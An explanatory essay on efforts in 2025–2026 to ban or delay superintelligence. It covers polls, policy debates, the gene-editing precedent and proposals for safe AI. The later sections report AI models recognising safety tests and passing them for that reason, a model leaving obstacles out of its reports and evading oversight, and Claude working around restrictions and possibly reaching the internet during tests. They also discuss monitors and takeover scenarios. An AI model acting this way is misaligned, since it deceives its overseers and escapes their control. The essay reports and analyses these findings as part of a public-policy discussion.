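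Bryson Gillette also gave respondents information that most Americans don't have. They read that many AI researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks. The description ended evenhandedly, with supporters expecting "enormous benefits" and critics warning of "extreme risks." If the questionnaire followed the order of the published report, people rated the benefits, the risks and the likelihood of harm "without proper safeguards" before giving their overall view, so the dangers would have been fresh in their minds.

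Some of the questions were confusing. When Bryson Gillette asked about reasons not to develop superhuman AI, 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason. A few people may really think so, but others probably lost track of the negatives and meant that extinction would be bad.

Of the people who scored well on a quiz about AI, 72% were "not bought in" on superhuman AI, compared with 49% of the low scorers. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so a high score partly reflects having heard alarming news about AI. Self-described advanced or expert users were more common among the supporters.

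### The objections

The statement's most persistent critic was Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan treated it as a demand to stop all AI. In November, Liron Shapira hosted a debate about it between Ball and Tegmark, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, on the podcast Doom Debates.

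Ball's first complaint was that "superintelligence" is too vague to put in a law. He expected that by about 2030 an AI might solve the outstanding problems in mathematics, outdo any human at law and coding, and speed up AI research, but still be unable to take over the world. A law meant to ban superintelligence might ban that system instead.

Tegmark said the vagueness was deliberate. He argued that people called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor," and that experts worked out the details once enough people agreed. Ball answered that child labor laws are much easier to implement. He seems to be right, because an inspector can look up a child's age but has no comparable record of what an AI could do.

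In the debate Tegmark suggested that the law could list unacceptable harms, such as overthrowing the government, and require companies to show independent experts that their AI would not cause them. The law would then not need to define superintelligence. He compared this to drug regulation and said that thalidomide had harmed more than a hundred thousand American babies. It actually harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. Very few of them were American, because a reviewer at the US drug agency had refused to approve the drug, which supports his argument better than his version does.

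Ball pointed out that Tegmark was proposing a licensing system and had spent little time defending the ban. The difference matters because a licensing agency could approve a superintelligence without scientific consensus or public support. Tegmark made the proposal easier to turn into law by leaving out most of what the institute had asked for.

Ball also worried that giving the public a say would let people block AI for reasons other than safety. He would not mind much if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, because he expected the vote to be no every time. But he thought a panel that included union representatives might block a safe and useful AI to protect jobs. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. Anyone who wants real public consent has to accept that possibility, since people who may lose their jobs are entitled to count that against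 a new technology.

Ball argued that without a worldwide agreement to enforce the ban, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible. But such an agreement might leave a single authorized group with a monopoly on the technology, which could lead to tyranny, the outcome Ball feared most. Mowshowitz denied that these were the only choices, and another commentator noted that governments already ban dangerous technologies without centralizing power.

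Tegmark thought China would restrain its own companies, because its leaders like control and would not let anyone build a machine that might replace them. This argument is reasonable while nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but it weakens as researchers learn how. A government whose scientists believed they had solved the problem would have a reason to build one at once, before the rest of the world agreed that it was solved. The ban might therefore be hardest to enforce just before its conditions were met.

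Ball's most serious objection was that nobody can find out by speculating whether superintelligence is safe. He argued that "you have to actually build the thing to some extent." He wrote that he would have said nothing if the signatories had opposed ever building superintelligence. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball.

Scientists can sometimes agree about a danger before they build anything. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the bomb would not set the atmosphere on fire. But in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force, because its designers had overlooked a reaction in the lithium. Researchers understand AI much less well than those physicists understood bombs.

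The ban would still allow research on weaker systems. One signatory doubted that this leaves much room, and wanted to prohibit human-level AI as well, because anyone who had it could make it superhuman by adding hardware. Another reader replied that too few people would have signed such a statement.

Ball favors nearly the reverse of the institute's order, with regulation coming after release. He told Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive." In the debate, he described companies releasing a technology, courts dealing with the harm, and lawmakers writing standards after years of experience. Tegmark agreed that this had worked for cars but did not think anyone should try it with hydrogen bombs. They disagree mostly because they estimate the risk differently. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark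 thought the chance of losing control was over 90% if governments did nothing.

### The same two conditions for edited babies

One of Mowshowitz's readers asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions. Biologists had tried to apply two very similar conditions ten years earlier. In December 2015, the American, British and Chinese scientific academies held a summit in Washington on human gene editing. The hardest question was germline editing, which changes eggs, sperm or embryos in ways that the resulting child can pass on.

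*On Human Gene Editing*, which the summit's organizers published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, said it would be irresponsible to use germline editing in patients until researchers had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application." Laboratory research on edited embryos could continue as long as nobody used one to start a pregnancy, so biologists could collect evidence about safety without breaking the rule. The proposed ban on superintelligence covers development itself, since a superintelligence might be dangerous while still in the laboratory.

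The demand for consensus on germline editing weakened before anyone defied it. According to *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context*, the US academies recommended in 2017 that regulators permit trials to prevent severe single-gene disorders. In July 2018 Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics concluded that editing future generations could be ethical in some circumstances. Reports from this period called for extensive public participation, which is much easier to achieve than consensus because officials can consult people and still go ahead whatever they say. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* repeats the German Ethics Council's observation that opinion had shifted from forbidding germline editing until the risks were worked out to permitting it "if risks are accurately determined."

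In November 2018, on the eve of a second summit, held in Hong Kong, news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to protect them from HIV. The girls had already been born. *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* notes that Chinese guidelines reportedly already prohibited such work, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. David Baltimore, who chaired both summits, called the case a failure of self-regulation by scientists (Wang, Chen and Li, 2018).

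The organizers condemned the experiment but did not repeat the demand for consensus. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) says it was time to define a "translational pathway" toward clinical trials. The criteria included independent oversight, a compelling medical need and long-term follow-up. The organizers expected public acceptance to vary by place and did not make it a condition.

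Campaigners objected immediately, recalling in a *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018) that the 2015 promise was supposed to reassure people that scientists could regulate themselves. The following March, Eric Lander, who had helped write the 2015 statement, and 17 others called for a moratorium in *Nature*. Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later* reports that they suggested it last five years, after which each country could go ahead if it met several conditions, including broad consensus among its own people. A World Health Organization committee called germline editing irresponsible but did not recommend a moratorium.

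The 2015 organizers had not given anyone the job of finding out whether society agreed, so there was no procedure to defend when He Jiankui ignored that condition. After the scandal, they dropped it and kept the condition that scientists could judge for themselves.

AI campaigners have so far kept their two conditions for lifting a ban, scientific consensus and public support. In March 2026 a coalition that included unions, religious groups and the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats both. The permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill doesn't include these conditions, so even if both were fully met, Congress would have to pass another law to lift it.

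The gene-editing rule had some force, since scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui and his career in China collapsed. But this happened only after he had broken the rule, and the harm was limited to a few children and perhaps their descendants. If the first superintelligence decides the outcome for everyone, a ban has to prevent even the first violation.

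## Promises of safe superintelligence and the evidence that it can be built

A ban on superintelligence that lasts until scientists agree it is safe will never end unless somebody works out how to make it safe. Since 2023, OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton have each offered the public a plan for a superintelligence that obeys people or cares about them. Yoshua Bengio, Anthony Aguirre and Mustafa Suleyman have proposed building something safer instead.

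### OpenAI's four-year plan

Only OpenAI set a deadline. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it said it would try to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the work. It wanted AI that would "follow human intent," but such an AI would be friendly only if the people directing it had good intentions.

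OpenAI admitted that it did not have a solution. Developers train AI partly by rating its answers, and people can't reliably rate the work of an AI much smarter than they are. The company therefore planned to start with an easier target:

1. It would build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human expert, with other AIs helping people to judge its work.
2. It would search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the network.
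3. It would train some misaligned models on purpose to find out whether its methods caught them.
4. It would then use huge amounts of computing power to scale up the AI researcher's work and align smarter systems step by step.

Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, discussed the plan in the podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023). He was optimistic partly because checking research is usually easier than doing it. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found. But some mistakes are very hard to spot, like the ones in the security proofs that Dai described, and an AI that wanted to mislead its makers would choose mistakes of that kind. The plan therefore has to start with an AI that can be trusted to do research, which nobody had built.

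The team's best-known experiment, from December 2023, tested whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger AI. The researchers had a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, label examples, and then trained GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They measured how far GPT-4 closed the gap between the small model's score and its own score when trained on correct answers. If the small model scores 60%, GPT-4 trained on correct answers scores 80%, and GPT-4 trained on the small model's labels scores 76%, then it has closed 16 points of a 20-point gap, or 80%. The best method came close to 80% on language tasks, but did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. The result is encouraging, but GPT-4 had probably already learned much of what it needed from human writing, and it had no reason to deceive its teacher.

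The program lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. These events are weak evidence about whether the method would have worked, but they show how easily a company can drop a promise that no law obliges it to keep.

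OpenAI also wrote in a footnote to its announcement that solving the problem includes convincing "the machine learning and safety community" that it has been solved. This is a useful standard, and the problem remains unsolved by it.

### Amodei on benefits and Hinton on mothers

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei described what the world might look like "if everything goes right." He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought that within five to ten years it could defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty.

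Amodei's argument is strongest on biology. He estimated that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and argued that scientists could have made many of them sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He concluded that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He allowed for delays that intelligence can't remove, such as the time cells take to grow.

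These are reasons to want a friendly superintelligence, and they have little to do with whether anyone can build one. Amodei wrote that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned AI "we're back to talking about risks." That is true by definition. In January 2026 he published a sequel about the risks, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as an attempt to jar people who underestimate them.

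Amodei explained that he had said little about the benefits because AI companies that praise their own technology sound like propagandists. The polling by Blue Rose Research suggests he was right to worry, since most Americans distrusted promises that AI would benefit everyone. But he also thought that fear was not enough to bring people together and that "we need hope as well."

Hinton sees hope in giving AI "maternal instincts." *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports the argument he made at a conference that August. He expects any smart AI with goals to try to stay alive and gain control, because both help it to achieve almost anything else, and he says people will not be able to dominate something much smarter than they are. He could think of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, which is a baby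 controlling its mother. He said most AIs with maternal instincts would keep them even if they could remove them, because they would not want us to die. Yudkowsky uses the same reasoning in his thought experiment about Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not want people to be killed.

This is a promise of friendly AI in nearly its original sense. However, *The 'Godfather of AI' Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With 'Maternal Instincts'* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Hinton did not know how to achieve it technically. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, because animals that neglected their young had fewer descendants. A developer would have to reward an AI for looking caring, which is easier to measure than care. Real maternal instincts also respond to appearances. A reed warbler will wear itself out feeding a cuckoo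 chick several times its size, because the chick's begging triggers its instinct to feed. Hibbard's mannequins would trigger an AI's instincts in the same way.

A baby also has no say in where the family lives. Some people would accept a superintelligence that lovingly made their decisions for them, as a mother does for a baby, but others would rather not have one at all.

Hinton repeated the idea in Toronto in 2026 and called it "the best I can do here, so far," according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. He also said that only motherly AIs would protect people from rogue ones, which assumes that the motherly AIs would be strong enough to do so. He has also called for a ban on superintelligence, which is compatible with this position because someone can want a ban and still prepare for it to fail.

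### Bengio's AI without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) offer a much more detailed plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that the danger comes from combining great intelligence with goals, and they propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts events but does not try to change them. It could speed up research and check what other AIs propose to do. They also suggest using it to help design a safer superintelligence, so this substitute for friendly AI might one day lead to friendly AI itself.

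*AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) gives a simple example of such a check. An AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and the Scientist AI estimates what is likely to happen if it does. If the estimated risk of harm is too high, the surrounding system blocks the patch.

The main difficulty is training a predictor that has no goals of its own. Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, and Bengio thinks they may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. His team would therefore label the training text differently. If somebody wrote "I don't want to die," the Scientist AI would learn that a particular person wrote those words on a particular date, and would try to explain that fact rather than imitate the words. If somebody wrote that a drug was safe, the AI would separately estimate whether the drug was safe.

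Developers would also never reward the Scientist AI for what happens after people read its predictions. Suppose an AI predicts that a bank will fail, and frightened customers withdraw their money until the bank does. If the AI were rewarded for being right, it could learn to cause such events. The Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data, which its predictions can't alter during training.

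In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published a theorem about this design. In simplified form, it says:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. But if *C* is a billion, the theorem guarantees nothing.

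Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small. To cause a great disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, which is unlikely by accident and which nothing in the training rewards. These arguments are plausible. But the inequality is close to simple arithmetic, so the result depends almost entirely on the two numbers, and Bengio and colleagues did not measure either one for a real system.

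They also say that the theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents built on top of the predictor. They list requirements for the step that separates facts from people's claims, but do not yet have a finished method for it.

Another problem, mentioned in the earlier paper, is that anyone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into it. A company that can make more money from agents would have a reason to do that, so the plan still needs a law or an industry that cares about safety.

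### Tools and specialists

Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the law should stop companies from building AI that matches or exceeds humans in autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once. He would welcome powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. AlphaFold, for example, would be allowed because it only predicts protein structures.

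He proposes a limit of 10²⁷ operations for training an AI and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. The second limit is 100,000 times the threshold in Hibbard's 2003 draft, and roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A computer running at that speed would reach the training limit in about four months.

Aguirre has the best evidence that his safe alternative can exist, because people already use many tools of this kind. The difficulty is keeping them as tools. A user can make a general chatbot much more autonomous by running it in a loop with internet access, and better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of operations. The limits on computation would therefore have to fall over time, as Yudkowsky said in 2023 of the limit he proposed.

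Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, also prefers specialist AIs but calls them superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he promises AI that always works for people, has limited autonomy, and tends to concentrate on one field (Suleyman, 2025). By the usual definition, an AI that is superhuman only at medicine is not a superintelligence. Suleyman told Semafor that speeding up at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission," and *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would give up some capability to keep people in control.

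Suleyman's main evidence is a Microsoft system for diagnosing illness. It solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20%. The doctors had to work without textbooks, search engines or colleagues, so the comparison favors the AI. It also measures only skill at diagnosis, and a system could be excellent at that without being safe. Suleyman argues that specialized systems are easier to contain, which seems reasonable. But he also promises everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, act and feel supported, and such a companion would not be very specialized.

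He wrote that nobody he had met, including safety researchers and AI developers, had a reassuring answer to the question of how to guarantee that a self-improving superintelligence is safe.

### What would count as showing it

People who ask for proof that friendly AI is possible may have quite different things in mind.

| Kind of evidence | What it could establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
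| Mathematical proof | A particular system never does some precisely defined thing, provided that certain assumptions hold. | Nobody has defined "harm" precisely, and the assumptions may be false. |
| Working theory | A design stays friendly for reasons that also apply in situations nobody has tested. | No such theory exists for large neural networks. |
| Tests on current models | These models behaved well in these situations. | A superintelligence may behave differently, and may recognize the tests. |
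| Written safety argument | The risk from a particular system in a particular use is low, with evidence for each step. | The builders usually write it, and one bad step can ruin it. |
| Agreement among experts | People who have studied the evidence find it convincing. | Experts can all make the same mistake. |

Nobody has a mathematical proof that an airliner won't crash. People fly because engineers have a good theory of flight and test each design against it, and because regulators examine the results. By analogy, an advocate of friendly AI could reasonably say researchers had "shown" it to be possible, even without a complete proof, if they had a theory they could use to identify the tests that mattered.

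The hardest part of a proof may be deciding what to prove. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Proofs of that kind are getting easier to produce, but nobody can state "this machine acts for the good of people" as exactly as a mathematician can state the Riemann hypothesis in one sentence.

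### The 2021 impossibility proof

Some people say that mathematicians have already proved that safe superintelligence is impossible. In January 2021, a journal published a proof that no procedure can always tell whether a program will harm people, and headlines reported that humans could never control a superintelligence. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues had circulated the argument in 2016 in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*.

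It builds on a result from 1936. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can take any program and any input and always determine correctly whether the program will eventually stop. The new proof goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect checker, which can always tell whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and write a new program around it. The new program runs *T* in isolation. If *T* ever stops, the new program then does something harmful.
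3. The new program therefore harms people if *T* stops, and is harmless if *T* runs forever.
4. Anyone with the perfect checker could use it on the new program to find out whether *T* stops.
5. Turing proved that nobody can do this for every *T*, so the perfect checker can't exist.

The proof is correct, but it is about judging every possible program. Even Yampolskiy (2020), who doubts that people can control advanced AI at all, noted in *On Controllability of AI* that it applies "only for arbitrary programs." Anyone can verify that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. A checker could avoid ever being wrong by answering "I don't know" whenever it can't establish that a program is safe or unsafe. Builders would then have to choose a design that the checker can approve, but they wouldn't need to judge every other program.

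A problem that is unsolvable in general can still be solved for the cases people care about. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss an example, "busy beavers," which are tiny programs that run for as long as possible for their size before stopping. No general procedure can identify them all. In 2016, the record for programs with five internal states was 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians had not settled whether about 40 other programs of that size ever stopped. In 2024, an online group of amateurs and professionals settled every remaining case and proved that the record was the true maximum.

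Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated something like this reply. They argued that people can prove things only about very restricted programs, and that a superintelligence would have to be general and respond to the whole state of the world. But generality doesn't always prevent proof. In 2009, researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires, although they wrote it in C, a language that can express essentially any program. The point about the state of the world is a better objection, because a proof about what the software does doesn't establish what will happen to people as a result.

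In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics. They suggest building AI from parts already proved safe and making sure that it always stops. In an earlier version, they describe a simple way to guarantee good behavior. A judge program examines each answer and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default, so the system's output is always safe by the judge's standard.

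But somebody has to write the judge, and a judge that approves only the word "no" would make any chatbot safe but useless. Testing every possible input is also infeasible. A message of 100 characters, at eight bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible forms, or more than 10²⁴⁰, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Safety is also harder to guarantee if a superintelligence can rewrite itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people can sometimes verify that a fixed system is safe at a given moment. But he proves that no algorithm can always determine whether a safe system will remain safe after its next change. He concludes that only an AI that has stopped developing can be guaranteed to stay safe.

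That conclusion is too strong for the same reason as before. Builders could design an AI to accept only changes that come with a proof that it will stay safe. It would reject some harmless improvements because it could not find the proofs, but it could still improve. MIRI spent years studying a difficulty with this approach. Mathematical systems of the relevant kind can't prove that they are free of contradictions, so an AI that relies on safety proofs has trouble trusting a successor that reasons in the same way. Even if researchers overcome this, the cautious AI would probably improve more slowly than a careless one, which would matter a great deal in a race.

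### What tests showed in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI advertised *GPT-6 Astra* as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model." But in an update to the model's technical report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company warned that finding no failures in its tests did not show that the model was reliable in other settings.

Simple statistics support that warning. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/*n* of the time. For a thousand tests, that limit is about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in real use as it does in testing.

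That assumption is getting harder to defend, because models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in AI, examined GPT-6 Astra and concluded, according to Transformer, that because of this awareness "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned.

Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI is friendly, and that a friendly AI always passes a safety test. If an unfriendly AI passes only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability of friendliness to 91%. But if an unfriendly AI recognizes the test and passes 99% of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 50.25%.

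OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card, which reports more signs of test awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The new model scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI also found it better at evading oversight in some tests. Mowshowitz thinks the similar scores mean the company is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

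Anthropic's tests had a different problem, which was that they were not contained. On July 23, 2026, Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests, and it stopped all such tests the same day after finding cases in which Claude might have reached the internet. The incidents involved three models, and the earliest dated from April, about three months before the company noticed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program the company later built to block such attempts and alert a person. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped.

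Anthropic considered the effects of those actions minimal. None of this proves that Claude has bad motives, and a less capable or less closely watched model might have done worse. But people who cannot yet predict Claude's behavior on an ordinary website have no basis for promising how a superintelligence will behave.

Looking inside the models would help with test awareness, because an AI might change its behavior during a test without hiding what produces that behavior. Anthropic already uses tools that translate some of a model's internal activity into text to help monitor its models. In December 2026, however, its interpretability team, which studies how the models work internally, wrote that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team had also dropped a complete explanation of a model's workings as its main goal because it was too difficult. A working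 theory of friendliness would probably need at least part of such an explanation.

The closest thing to a written safety argument is a 2025 report in which Anthropic argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. The report is useful because it makes a specific claim that outsiders can challenge. But it covers only particular models and leaves out deliberate misuse by people. A sound argument about today's models may also depend on things they can't do, many of which a superintelligence could do.

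### What experts think

Experts have not agreed that alignment can be solved, and surveys seldom ask them directly. In a large 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 57% of AI researchers called alignment harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Alignment could be that hard and still be solvable, and these answers are old for a field that changes so quickly.

The companies' recent statements are more cautious than their advertising. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that when OpenAI launched the model, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an aligned AI should act "with love for humanity," but also that AI is "grown, more than designed." Anthropic's alignment lead had acknowledged the same month that the company had no clear solution for superintelligence. Both companies have strong commercial reasons to announce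 a solution if they think they have one, so their admissions are fairly good evidence that they don't.

### "Possible," "shown" or "not ruled out"

An advocate who tells voters that scientists have shown how to build a friendly superintelligence is wrong. Bengio's theorem comes closest to a proof, but it is about a predictor that nobody has built at full scale and that is meant to have no goals, including friendly ones.

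Safe superintelligence has not been ruled out. The impossibility proofs still allow a particular design to be safe, and no experiment has shown that every superintelligence must be dangerous.

The word "possible" is trickier, because people use it both for anything that might turn out to be true and for things they know how to do. Advocates have one argument that goes a little beyond "not ruled out." Some people are both very intelligent and reliably kind, so the two qualities can exist in the same mind. But nobody has ever had the power of a superintelligence, and even good parents can't guarantee that a child will be kind. An advocate can honestly say, "I think it's possible," as long as she gives her reasons and doesn't present her opinion as a finding.

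She can be more confident about substitutes for superintelligence. Narrow tools such as AlphaFold already do some of what people hope to get from it, though nobody knows how much of the rest they could do.

An honest version for a general audience might be: "Nobody knows how to build a superintelligence we could trust. It may be possible, and some serious people are trying to find out, but none of them has yet shown that it is."

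## Public alarm, polls and proposed laws in 2026

In 2026, many people who build AI began to say in public that superintelligence could kill everyone and that nobody knows how to control it, as campaigners had said for years. Polls found that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, and by December members of Congress had drafted several bills to restrain it. The case for friendly AI played little part in the warnings, polls or bills.

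### The warnings of July and September

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face that later horrified Engagious' focus groups. The same month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to use those tools to slow it down.

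Sanders and Casar announced on September 3 that they would propose a permanent ban on superintelligence. Five days later Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He said both companies were "gambling with our lives," Common Dreams reported. Other researchers backed him. Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, considered the risk from present models low but put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jonathan Richard Schwarz had left DeepMind over a different danger, the concentration of power in these companies, which a technical solution to alignment would not remove.

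On September 12, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. He warned that AI agents acting together might seize the whole internet in as little as six months to a year, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis agreed that development should slow down. Rivals have a reason to agree, because no company would lose its lead if all of them had to slow down. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause, when it might have had to pause alone.

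President Trump replied on social media two days later, calling the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He seems to have meant that the executives had a hidden motive. They might, since strict rules can keep out smaller competitors, but people who criticize their own product even though it hurts them are usually more believable as a result.

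On September 15, Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders complained there that the public had had "virtually no input into the AI revolution," Common Dreams reported, and that a handful of very rich people were making almost all the decisions. Hibbard had made much the same complaint in 2003. People who disagree about nearly everything else share this demand for a say over AI, but it doesn't specify what they would want done.

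Trump did not accept a ban and told the United Nations that the United States would encourage superintelligence. But he signed an accord that month with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and relies mostly on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

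### What the polls asked

The September polls differ in their respondents as well as their questions. Data for Progress, a progressive firm, asked likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal. The London firm Public First surveyed adults online for Politico, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives a breakdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers an online Reuters/Ipsos poll. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Bryson Gillette, which had polled for the Future of Life Institute a year earlier.

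*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes what is probably the most representative sample. The research center NORC recruits its panel by random selection and interviews some members by telephone, so it reaches people who would never sign up for online surveys.

| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, published September 9 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Pausing advanced AI until there are rules, and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
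| Politico, September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico, same survey | 2,064 adults | Pausing or continuing the development of more advanced AI | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
| Reuters/Ipsos, ended September 20 | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI down would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
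| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Bryson Gillette, late September | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building superintelligence | 58% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, same survey | 1,000 registered voters | How much control humans would keep over it | 61% little or none |

People seem most willing to support the mildest request. Among respondents who took a side, 81% favored a slowdown in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% favored the Sanders and Casar proposal in the Data for Progress poll, and 61% favored the pause in Politico's poll. Among all respondents, support for the slowdown (55%) was lower than support for the proposal (68%) because about a third of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents didn't take a side. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reported from its own September poll that Americans want to slow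 AI development but not stop it.

The proposal may have polled better than Politico's pause because it came with a reason and an end point, while Politico offered continued development as the alternative. Data for Progress also combined two policies in one question, so someone who wanted a temporary pause but had doubts about a permanent ban could only accept or reject both. The firm ran its poll before Sanders and Casar unveiled the text of their bill, so some of the 68% may not have wanted the bill's very broad definition of superintelligence.

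Politico's headline figure of 63% who think AI could destroy humanity includes everyone who called the risk moderate. Only 37% called it significant or almost certain. Data for Progress got a similar result in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, where 60% to 65% agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival, though someone who thinks the risk is small or distant could also agree with that wording. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that Data for Progress ran the survey with Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strong AI rules.

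The September warnings may not have changed many minds. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but the poll's margin of error was three points, so the rise could be due to chance. Most of the alarm was probably there before Coxon resigned, and his resignation gave politicians a reason to respond to it.

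Voters also doubt that politicians will respond well. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither party.

### Expecting to lose control

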